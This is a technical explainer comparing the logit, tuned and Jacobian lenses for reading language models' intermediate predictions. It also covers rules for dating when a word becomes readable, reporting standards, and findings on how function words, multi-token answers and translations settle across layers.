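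The three stages might reflect the lens as much as the model. J averages over everything between a layer and the end, so it may be inaccurate for layers far from the end. Near the end, J approaches the identity, so the Jacobian lens becomes the plain logit lens and has to show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in the first third could mean either that these layers contain nothing for the lens to read or that the lens fails to read what is there. They also acknowledge that they drew the later boundary after looking at the results.

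The researchers also tested the first boundary without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the vector of a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at a threshold, so something in the model does change at that depth. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers lack readable words, and the names of unblended countries in fact began to appear in the lens after only a few layers.

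### Testing the lenses against each other

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that does not appear in the prompt and is not the answer. They counted how often this word was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was modest on questions that need two facts in sequence and on word associations, and large on multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhymes and misspelled words.

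The tuned lens came last, and it found almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. The next token at those positions was a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens learns to predict the next token, so these tests penalise it for doing what it was trained to do. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction, the order was nearly reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the plain lens through most of the network.

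They also compared the lenses on one question whose answer, "red", requires the model to identify Mars first. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The plain lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards.

Their explanation is that the tuned lens detects early what kind of token is coming and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 could mean only that the next word should be a colour and that red is a common one. Asking the same question about a blue planet would help to show whether the answer itself is really available that early. If the lens still showed "red" at layer 38, its reading for Mars would have been correct only by luck. Gurnee and colleagues picked this prompt to illustrate the weaknesses of the other lenses,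 so it doesn't show how common such readings are.

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so a word of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", can appear only as a fragment like "phot". To find directions for whole words, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to write short passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the model's states at the end of those passages, and compared that average with the averages for other words. This "template lens" could read "photosynthesis", but it sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The two methods have little in common except that both fit a linear predictor to what the model is about to say.

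Some of the Jacobian lens's readings make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they fail to recognise. The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" can all rank high, but the list doesn't show how they are connected.

### What others found with the Jacobian lens

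The outside reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found its comparison of lenses persuasive. However, they expect the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and regard it as an approximation of how the model stores intermediate results.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, tested smaller models with an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Jacobian lens placed "Paris" in the top five as early as layers 7 to 13, while the plain lens ranked it in the hundreds to thousands until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, "Paris" reached first place at layer 25 under the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 under the plain lens.

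The readings from Gemma show that a word can become readable six layers earlier or later depending on the lens. It is less certain whether the model had worked out the answer by layer 25, because "Paris" is closely associated with the Eiffel Tower and could rank high in any text that mentions the tower. The middle layers also showed "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy". A prompt asking for the country's currency would be a useful comparison, since "Paris" should rank lower there if its rank depends on the question.

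*JLence* also found the three stages in how often each lens's top word matched the model's. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens did better, matching the model's top word 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the plain lens. The 7-billion-parameter result seems to conflict with the one for Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens predicted less well at most depths, so the ranking probably varies between models. The paper's claim that interventions with the lens affect only some abilities did not replicate in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

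*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a more negative result. The plain lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In the early layers of the small model, the token's median rank was in the thousands under the Jacobian lens and at most 43 under the plain lens. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer ranks up to twentyfold, but the plain lens still did better everywhere.

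This alone isn't much of a contradiction, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at recovering the next token. A second test, on the tokens one to five places further on, is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, which should help it reveal those tokens, but it did worse at every distance. The initial fit used only 30 sequences, though increasing this to 150 hardly changed the outcome, and the plain lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens may need larger models, but tests on two sizes of GPT-2 can't establish that.

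### Why the two lenses can give different dates

Both lenses multiply the state by a matrix. The tuned lens's matrix is trained to find the final prediction that usually goes with a given state, while the Jacobian lens's matrix estimates which words a state like this one makes the model more likely to output, averaged over many texts. The reviewer illustrates the difference with the concept "basketball". A fitted predictor like the tuned lens will include whatever usually follows when that concept is present, such as conclusions the model doesn't compute until later layers. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of an increase in the concept too small to trigger that later processing.

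The toy model can illustrate the difference if we add a third number to each state and a zero in that place to every output vector. After the second layer, the state in sentence A is (1, 0.8, 1), and in some other sentences the third number is 0. In sentence A the third layer always adds (−0.4, 0.8) to the first two numbers, and the model outputs "day", but the reason for this addition varies. For simplicity, the Jacobian here covers only the current position.

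| Why the third layer adds (−0.4, 0.8) | Top word after layer 2, tuned lens | Top word after layer 2, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| It adds this to every state | "day" | "the" |
| It multiplies (−0.4, 0.8) by the third number | "day" | "day" |
| It responds to a cue at an earlier position, and the third number happens to be 1 whenever the cue is present | "day" | "the" |
| It adds this whenever the third number is above 0.5 | "day" | "the" |

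A fully trained tuned lens gives "day" in every row, because each rule lets it predict the final output exactly from the state after the second layer. In the first row, the correction comes entirely from b. In the third row, A uses the third number even though no later layer does.

The Jacobian lens responds only to what changes the output. In the second row, increasing the third number by a small amount moves the final state by that amount times (−0.4, 0.8). The lens therefore gives (0.6, 1.6) and ranks "day" first. In the first and third rows, changing the state does not affect what the third layer adds, so J is the identity and the lens gives the same reading as the plain lens.

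The Jacobian lens fails in the last row because the third layer uses the third number only as a switch. A small change from 1 to 0.99 doesn't flip the switch, so the derivative is zero and the lens misses the dependence. Real layers contain many steps that are partly switch-like, so a word that appears late under the Jacobian lens may still depend on something in an earlier state.

A word can also become readable earlier under the Jacobian lens than under another lens because the Jacobian lens isn't limited to the next position. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to 24. Under the plain lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26, together with "legs", and "eight" followed at layer 29. "Spiders" would not be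 a natural next word, but the model might well write it later.

### Choosing a readout

The tuned lens is the natural choice for finding out when the final word becomes predictable from the state. It is also the safest of the three for comparing different models, because the plain lens fails on some of them for reasons unrelated to when they compute the word. Results from early layers need to be checked for how much b contributes alone. A lens trained on a base model often works on its fine-tuned versions too.

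The Jacobian lens suits questions about intermediate words, such as whether the model identified Mars before it answered "red". It is a poor way to find the layer at which the next token becomes readable across ordinary text, and the evidence for it in small models is mixed. The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has ready-made matrices to download for some open models.

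The plain lens is the narrowest test, showing only whether the state already points towards a word's output vector. It needs no fitting, yet Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful from the upper middle layers on. The choice of lens hardly matters in the last few layers, because all three lenses converge on the model's next token. For earlier layers, reporting the layer where a word becomes readable means little without naming the lens. Running a second lens on the same text shows how much the result depends on that choice.

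## Deciding when a word counts as readable

A lens gives a word one rank per layer, and we need a rule to turn those ranks into a single moment. Suppose a twelve-layer model ends up predicting a certain word, and a lens ranks that word as follows:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 900 | 40 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

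The word takes the lead after layer 3, loses it twice and holds it for good from layer 9. Different rules pick different layers:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| First time in the top 50 | 2 |
| First time in first place | 3 |
| In the top ten from then on | 3 |
| In the top five from then on | 5 |
| In first place from then on | 9 |

Two researchers who agree on every rank could therefore report different depths, one saying that the word becomes readable a quarter of the way through the model and the other saying three quarters.

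### First and last crossings

The first crossing is the earliest layer at which the word reaches a chosen rank. Gupta and colleagues use it to study the minimum computation that a token requires. But a word can briefly rank first by chance, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Checking more layers makes a chance crossing more likely. If a word had a 5% chance of ranking first by luck at each of ten early layers, independently, it would do so at least once in about 40% of texts. Neighbouring layers share most of their state, so the true figure would be lower, but first crossings still tend to be too early.

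The last crossing is the layer from which the word stays within the chosen rank until the end. It depends only on the last layer where the word falls outside that rank. Had our word ranked first instead of second after layer 8, its last crossing would have been layer 6 instead of layer 9, and a tiny difference between two logits can decide which rank it gets. Gupta and colleagues repeated their comparisons with last crossings and found the same qualitative pattern, which supports their ordering of the words but not any particular layer number.

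There are several names for the point where the word a model finally predicts moves into first place and stays there until the last layer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) call the update that causes this a saturation event, and the layer where it happens the saturation layer. In 2,000 examples, they found 1,579 saturation events in a 24-layer GPT-2 and 1,184 in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, counting only feed-forward blocks before the last layer.

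In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) had already used the same rule for image classifiers, calling it "prediction depth". At each layer, they took a vote on the class among the 30 training images with the most similar internal states. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer at that layer and every later one. Belrose and colleagues applied the measure to language models, using a lens instead of the vote. For our word, the saturation layer and the prediction depth are both 9.

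*Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines saturation layers for the top-ranked token and for those ranked below it. Under this definition, a word that ranks first only at the last layer has no saturation layer. The paper's experiments also exclude any word that settles after 85% of the model's depth, to leave enough layers for studying what happens next. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the cutoff is layer 40, which would exclude the example in the paper's diagram, a token that settles at layer 44. The restriction suits the paper's question, but an average over the remaining words would make the model appear to settle earlier than it does.

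Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, look instead for the layer where average rank improves most steeply. For our word, this rule picks layer 2, where the rank improves by 860 places, but only to 40th. Measured as a ratio, the biggest improvement is at layer 3, where the word moves from 40th to first. Their study largely avoids the problem because it uses multiple-choice questions and ranks only the four answer labels against each other.

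### Ranks, probabilities and whole distributions

A word's rank doesn't show how far ahead of the others it is, and its probability may not show whether it ranks first. As *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out, a probability of 0.01 may be enough for first place after "The", where almost anything can follow, but would be low for the right continuation of "Harriet Tub". A fixed probability threshold therefore makes words seem to become readable late in contexts that allow many continuations.

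The KL divergence from the final output depends on every token's probability, so it can keep falling long after the top word has settled. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports this pattern in models of protein sequences, where the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer while later layers adjust the other probabilities. Researchers who wait for the divergence to reach zero would date those predictions to the last layer.

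A looser threshold can count a prediction as settled while the wrong word is still on top. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. They treat a token as settled once this divergence from the final output falls to 0.5. In the toy model's sentence A, the divergence is already 0.23 bits after the first layer, although the wrong word, "the", leads "day" by 65% to 19%. Distributions over a full vocabulary overlap less easily, but the same error can occur whenever two words share most of the probability.

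Chen and colleagues' rule is in effect a first crossing, although they describe it as a strict notion of settling. It uses the lowest divergence reached so far, which can never rise, so a token still counts as settled even if a later layer moves the prediction away from the final one.

Storing only some of the token probabilities can also change the KL divergence. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) keeps only the top 256 tokens per layer and assigns each missing token a probability of one in a billion before rescaling. If a word has a final probability of 70% but is missing from an early layer's list, it contributes about 20.6 bits to the KL divergence before rescaling. If its real probability at that layer was one in 100,000, it should contribute 11.3 bits.

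### Looking back and reading forward

A researcher who traces a word back through the layers already knows which word to look for. Someone who had only the ranking after layer 5 would see that word in third place, with no sign that it would later rank first. This selection effect can make an early layer's ranking seem to predict the final word much better than it does.

An early layer can score well in hindsight on a word just because it ranks that word first so often. Suppose a model's final prediction is "the" at 50 of 1,000 text positions, and an early layer ranks "the" first at 400 positions, including 40 of those 50. "The" was then readable at rank 1 in 80% of the cases where the model finally predicted it, but only 10% of the layer's "the" guesses matched the final prediction.

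The flip rate is the share of a layer's top-ranked tokens that differ from the final prediction. It measures how often someone reading the layers in order would be wrong to take the current top token as the final one. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the model eventually replaced the first layer's top token almost 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most frequent tokens in the language, and nearly always when it was outside the thousand most frequent.

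The top-1 match rate is the share of positions where a layer's top-ranked token matches the final prediction, so over all positions it equals 100% minus the flip rate. The two rates may not add up to 100% within groups if researchers group the positions differently for each rate. Gupta and colleagues group flip rates by the frequency of the early guess, which is known at the early layer, but they group match rates by the part of speech of the final word, which is known only after the last layer.

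Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it can be computed without knowing the final word. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the depth at which the lens's entropy falls below a threshold. If one token has 90% of the probability in a vocabulary of 50,257, the entropy is at most about 2 bits, however the rest is spread. But low entropy shows only that the probability is concentrated, not that it is concentrated on the final word. With the plain lens, an entropy rule would count GPT-2's next word as readable before the first layer, because the input token has nearly all the probability there.

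Early exit uses forward reading to save time by stopping the computation before the last layer. Geva and colleagues built an exit rule for their 16-layer model by comparing the strongest feed-forward contributions at each layer with those seen in earlier saturation events. The word at the chosen exit matched the final prediction 94.1% of the time, and the rule saved 3.2 layers on average. So, at least in that model, some of what can be seen in hindsight can also be detected before the later layers run.

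### Averages over many texts

If ten words each jump from rank 1,000 to rank 1 in a single step, one at each layer from 1 to 10, then with each layer their average rank falls by about 100 places and the match rate rises by 10 percentage points. Both curves look like steady refinement, even though each word's rank changes only once.

If most words jump in rank at the same layer, the jump still shows in the average. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tracked the names of three emotions through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using 30 prompts for each. The median rank stayed around 10,000 up to layer 22 and was 2 or better at layer 23. Because the jump is so sharp, a threshold of the top five would pick out the same layer as the top 50, which the study used.

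The spread helps tell the two situations apart. On one set of science questions, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the average rank of Qwen's eventual answer among the four options improved from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25, and its standard deviation fell from 1.09 to 0.20, so nearly every question had switched by then. In Llama, the average rank improved from 2.35 to 1.42 at layer 18, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.01 to 0.62, so many questions were still unsettled. A histogram of crossing layers would show this directly.

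Match rates also let gains and losses cancel out. Balogh examined the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small at 77,950 mostly predictable positions. The block moved the correct word into first place at 7,674 of them and out of it at 3,530. An accuracy curve shows only the net gain of 4,144, though the block changed whether the correct word ranked first at more than 11,000 positions.

Layer positions are easier to compare between models as fractions of total depth, because layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but only 80% of the way through Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model with 40 layers. On three of four question sets, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found the steepest improvement at layer 18 in Llama (56% of its depth) and layer 32 in Granite (80%). However, equal fractions may not represent equal amounts of computation.

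The fraction of the model's depth at which a word settles depends on how the layers are numbered. Our word settles at layer 9 of 12, which is 75%. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* numbers the layers from 0 and divides by the last index, which gives 8/11, or 73%. That study counts a token as late from 75% upwards, so our word would be late under the first convention but not the second.

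### Which word to look for

The target can be the model's own prediction or the word that actually comes next in the text. By definition, the model's own prediction ranks first at the last layer, but the actual next word may never rank first. In Balogh's test with the tuned lens, an average crossing layer could therefore be computed for only the 47% of words that ranked first at some point.

A model can also settle firmly on a wrong answer. On a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen's eventual choice had an average rank of 1.05 among the four options after layer 25, but the top-ranked option was correct only 40% of the time. The eventual choice is the right target for measuring when the model settles, whereas accuracy measures when the correct answer becomes available. When a model samples its output at random, the token it writes may not be its top prediction, so researchers studying generated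 text have to specify which of the two they track.

Keeping only correct answers can change a result. Gupta and colleagues did this for factual questions because a correct answer has a clear end, whereas a wrong one may run on into other text. In a follow-up, they had Gemini 2.5 mark where the wrong answers ended. The first token of a multi-token answer appeared later than a single-token answer when the answers were correct, but not when they were wrong.

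Words that the tokenizer splits raise a further problem because the lens ranks individual tokens, so "New York City" has no single rank. Gupta and colleagues find the layer at which each token becomes readable separately, at the position where the model predicts that token. When the model predicts "York", "New" is already in the text, which makes "York" much easier to predict, and later tokens do tend to become readable at earlier layers. The layer for "York" therefore doesn't show when the whole name becomes readable.

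*Hidden Commitment* (2026) scores each of two possible answers by its first token only. This is simple, but it can't distinguish "New York" from "New Delhi" because both start with "New". Across 30 items, the median onset of the preference depended on the measure. It was layer 4.5 by this score, and layers 11 and 15 by two measures of the model's internal activity. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal avoid answers that span several tokens by checking that every answer label, such as "A" or "ii", is a single token.

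### What a study should report

A date for a word means little without five pieces of information: the readout, the threshold, the crossing rule, the target and a baseline.

The choice of readout can even reverse the direction of a result. Belrose and colleagues tested whether examples that Pythia-12B learned late in training also had a high prediction depth. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the plain lens. A study should therefore also give the reason for its choice. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), for example, uses the plain lens in order to measure how close a state is to giving the answer directly.

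Once the ranks are saved, researchers can try different thresholds and crossing rules with little extra computation. Reporting both the first and last crossing shows how often the word stopped meeting the threshold in between. When defining the target word, researchers should state how they treat words split into several tokens, wrong answers, and words that never cross the threshold.

The baseline is the result we would expect if the state held no relevant information. With four options, it is easy to calculate. The average rank would be 2.5 and the accuracy 25%, close to what Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured just before the switch. Over a whole vocabulary it is harder, because some token always ranks first, even for a random vector. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) calculates how closely the best-aligned token would match a random vector by chance. For Phi-2, the squared cosine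 is 0.89%. In the difference between Phi-2's states in two contrasting contexts, "fried" ranked first at layer 5 with only 0.6%, below the chance level, partly because its output vector is long.

For a common word, a stricter baseline is the word's rank in unrelated texts. A full report on our twelve-layer example might then read: "Under the tuned lens, the model's own prediction first reached rank 1 after layer 3 of 12 and stayed there from layer 9 onward. After layer 3, the same word also ranked first in 30% of unrelated texts."

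## Which words become readable early and which late

Words such as "the" and "of" usually reach the top of the ranking within the first few layers, while most nouns and verbs get there more than halfway through the model. Gupta and colleagues measured this gap with the tuned lens in four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

### Function words and content words

The researchers cut paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random word boundaries and gave each model the text before the cut, called the prefix. They traced the word that the model ranked first at its last layer, even if the article continued differently. They used spaCy, a language-analysis program, to sort these words into six classes: determiners ("the", "a", "this"), adpositions (mostly prepositions, such as "of" and "in"), punctuation, adjectives, verbs and nouns. Each model received 100,000 prefixes per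 class. For each class, the researchers averaged the first layer at which the predicted word reached a given rank.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average. Adjectives, verbs and nouns reached it closer to layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it much earlier than the content words.

The top-1 match rate shows the same pattern. At layer 10, the top word matched the model's final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word. Chance crossings affect this measure less, but it still favours words that a layer ranks first by default.

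Determiners could become readable at layer 5 on average even if most of them don't become readable at that layer. If three quarters of them first reached the top rank at layer 1 and the rest at layer 17, the average would be 5. A split like this is plausible because, after Pythia's first layer, the top-ranked token is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time. "The" could therefore reach the top rank there almost by default, while "every" would reach it only after the model has taken in more of the sentence.

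The four models date from 2019 to 2024, and the largest has about 8 billion parameters, so the layer numbers may not carry over to newer and larger models. The final word becomes readable late in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that result pools all kinds of words and comes from the Jacobian lens, so it doesn't contradict the finding that determiners become readable early in Pythia and Llama.

### Answers of several tokens

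Gupta and colleagues also timed answers to factual prompts, such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which should continue with "New York City". They took the prompts from MQuAKE, a collection of 9,218 facts, and kept those that the model answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, the tokens first reached rank 1 at roughly these layers:

| Token | Prompts | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 1,397 | 15 |
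| First token of a three-token answer | 409 | 27 |
| Second token | 846 | 20 |
| Third token | 924 | 12 |

The later tokens of a name are easier to predict because the start of the name is already in the text. The match rates show the same pattern as the crossings. At early layers, the later tokens of an answer matched the final prediction far more often than the first token did.

The rows of the table use different sets of prompts, however. The third token has more than twice as many prompts as the first, probably because a model often gets the end of a name right once it has the beginning. Comparing all three positions within the same answers would be cleaner. Still, if the model failed on the hardest first tokens, leaving them out of the average would make the first token seem to become readable earlier than it does, so the real gap may be wider than the table suggests.

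It is less clear why the first token of a long answer appears so much later than a one-token answer. The gap was about 10 to 12 layers in Pythia-6.9B and about five in Llama3-8B, where one-token answers appeared around layer 20 and the first tokens of longer answers around layer 25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of the name before it can produce the first token. Another possible explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of names. Tokenizers split rarer words, so one-token answers are likely to be better-known names.

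The gap disappeared for wrong answers. If anticipating later tokens took extra layers, the gap should have remained, because a wrong three-token name also has two tokens after the first. Gupta and colleagues propose that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Frequency could also explain the change if models produce famous names when they lack the right answer, but the experiment didn't test this. The order of tokens within an answer mostly stayed the same. In all four models, the second token of a wrong two-token answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first, and so did the third token of a longer wrong answer.

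When the prompt offers a fixed list of answers, those answers become readable well before the model's choice among them. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a new question, either a multiple-choice question with options A to D or a sentence to label as "positive" or "negative". In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options usually reached the top ranks by the middle of the model. After that, the top choice on multiple-choice questions kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" ranked higher on average than "negative" until the last layer.

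If a study counted an answer as readable once it ranked in the top four, multiple-choice answers would count as readable in the first half of the model. But by then the model may only have narrowed its prediction to the four answer letters. The top-ranked words can also include an answer the task didn't offer, as "neutral" was in the middle layers in one Llama3-8B example.

### Word class, frequency or the preceding word

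"The" becomes readable early, which could be because it is a function word, because it is one of the most common tokens in English, or because it is easy to guess after "of" or "in". Gupta and colleagues did not match their word classes on frequency, and they attribute the early readability of function words largely to how common those words are. Their results therefore don't show that a model handles grammatical words differently from equally common and predictable nouns.

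To separate the three explanations, we need words for which their predictions differ. Balogh gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where "Lincoln" is already the top-ranked word after the first of the twelve layers when it follows "Abraham". "Lincoln" is a content word and far rarer than "the", so both word class and frequency suggest that it should become readable late. It becomes readable early because the word before it makes it easy to predict.

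By contrast, in a sentence about the speed of light, the word "second" becomes GPT-2 Small's top prediction only at the last layer. "Second" is a common word, but many other units could follow "per", so the model needs the rest of the sentence. In another of Balogh's examples, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh layer. "Plasma" appearing late in the larger GPT-2 fits the same explanation, since almost anything could follow the words just before it, "when people say". These are hand-picked examples, so they show that the exceptions exist but not how common they are.

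There is also a plausible mechanism for the early "Lincoln". A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about one billion parameters for a small set of weights that would behave like a bigram model. They froze the weights and trained a mask to keep some and set the others to zero, so as to minimise

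cross-entropy(bigram prediction, prediction of the reduced model) + λ × (share of weights kept)

The first term is low when the reduced model gives high probability to the tokens that tend to follow the current one. The second term increases with each extra weight, and λ sets by how much. The search did not change the input vectors, the output matrix or the normalisation factors.

To check the result, Chang and Bergen compared the two models' surprisals, the negative log probabilities they gave to the actual next token. The correlation was above 0.95 in every model tested. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the input and output matrices were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The largest share of these weights was in the feed-forward block of the first layer.

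A layer whose weights are all zero adds nothing to the running sum. So to the extent that the surviving weights are in the first layer, the reduced model applies its output matrix directly to the state after that layer, as the logit lens does. The first layer also adds information about word order, which GPT-2's direct path from input to output can't represent.

When Chang and Bergen ran the search on a model with random weights, it also placed most of the bigram weights in the first feed-forward block, so the location may partly reflect the architecture and the search method. But the correlations were lower in the untrained model, and removing the bigram weights from the trained models badly damaged their predictions. Chang and Bergen also found, without using a mask, that the first layer sharply rotates the states away from the input tokens and towards the final states from which the model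 predicts the next token.

If many words are predictable from the preceding token and the others need more context, we might expect two waves of words to become readable. Balogh's tuned-lens readings of GPT-2 Small show roughly this pattern. They record when the actual next token first ranked first:

| Stage | Share of all tokens | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of layer 1 | 9.7% | – |
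| Layers 2 to 5 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Layers 6 to 12 | 31.9% | 4.6% |
| Never | 53.0% | – |

About a fifth of the tokens that ever ranked first did so by the end of the first layer. Few more did so over the next four layers, and the main group followed after that. The early group may contain many words that complete pairs like "Abraham Lincoln", or it may consist largely of "the" and commas, which the tuned lens predicts by default. The figures don't divide the tokens by word class or frequency, so we can't determine the proportions from them.

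Some function words become readable early for the same reason as "Lincoln". Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, ran the plain lens on GPT-2 with a sentence about the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In "figure in" and "field of", the second word became readable in an early layer and stayed readable through the last. "In" and "of" are very common, but "figure" and "field" also make them likely. A fair test of frequency's effect would compare "of" after "field" with "of" after a word that gives no hint of it.

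*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* comes closer to such a separation, though it asks a different question.

In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from a model's hidden states and applied it to "up" in phrases such as "give up". The classifier's score was lower for more frequent phrases and, independently, for more predictable ones. The effect of predictability emerged early in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from 2025, and in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but later in smaller models. These results concern how a model represents a word it has already read, but the same kind of analysis, with the crossing layer in place of the classifier's score, could show how much frequency and predictability each contribute to early readability.

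The timing can also change when the question and answer stay the same. In a second experiment, Kongmanee gave a model a question with several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The correct token typically first ranked highest in the middle or later layers. When the document was in the middle of a long input, the token first ranked highest at a similar depth but needed many more layers to settle. Word class and frequency can't explain this difference, because only the document's position changed.

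### Late in the model and late in training

Predictions that settle in later layers also tend to settle later in training. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training snapshots. For each multiple-choice question, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed. They calculated the rank correlation between this step and the answer's prediction depth in the final snapshot.

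With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they reported, though its size varied a great deal:

| Task | Rank correlation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 0.156 | 60.0% |
| MNLI (a larger task of the same kind) | 0.395 | 40.4% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.498 | 21.4% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.530 | 91.9% |
| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.660 | 76.1% |

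The plain lens gave a lower correlation on eight of the eleven tasks, and a negative one on two.

Belrose and colleagues use "iteration learned" for the training step at which the model's answer stops changing, whether that answer is right or wrong. On LogiQA, Pythia-12B did slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the correlation was close to 0.5.

One explanation is that simple predictions need few layers and are also the first that a model learns. Bigram predictions fit this well because they depend largely on the first layer and models learn them early. According to Chang and Bergen, models rely too heavily on bigram predictions early in training, and in Pythia-1B the compact bigram subnetwork was most accurate at around step 4,000 of 143,000.

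But near-ties between answers could produce the same correlation. If a model gives its top two options almost equal scores, a small weight change late in training can switch its answer, and so can a small update from one of the last layers. Such a question would settle late on both measures even if answering it took no complicated reasoning. Comparing questions with similar final margins between the top two options would help separate these explanations. The test also used questions rather than ordinary next words, so it doesn't establish that models learn nouns later than determiners.

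### When another form of the word comes first

A word can seem to become readable late because the model's middle layers favour its translation in another language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied this in Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives a fifth French word, "fleur". The model correctly outputs 花, the Chinese word for flower, but the plain logit lens shows the English "flower" in intermediate layers.

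To measure this, the researchers chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2 and have a single-token English translation. They could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the lens at each layer. The tasks were translating a word into Chinese, repeating a Chinese word, and filling a gap in a Chinese sentence.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly until it jumped in the last five layers. The same pattern appeared in all three sizes of Llama-2, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, and results were similar for German, French and Russian. The Chinese repetition task was an exception,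 because the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. In the other languages' repetition tasks, English still rose first.

These predictions would appear to become readable at the end of the model if a study tracked only the Chinese token, but around the middle if it accepted either language. For such words, a late crossing partly reflects when the model chooses the word's form, and the meaning may be available much earlier.

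Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that Llama-2's middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to the English tokens than to the Chinese ones. Another interpretation is that the model represents an English word and then translates it. The lens can't distinguish between the two, because it has to express every state as a ranking of tokens and would show "flower" in either case.

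The choice of lens matters here too. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to turn any state, even one that resembles an English word, into the final Chinese prediction. It would probably show the Chinese word earlier and hide the English one. The plain lens, however, gave nearly uniform predictions in the first half of the layers, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15, so it can't show whether those layers already hold the concept in some other form.

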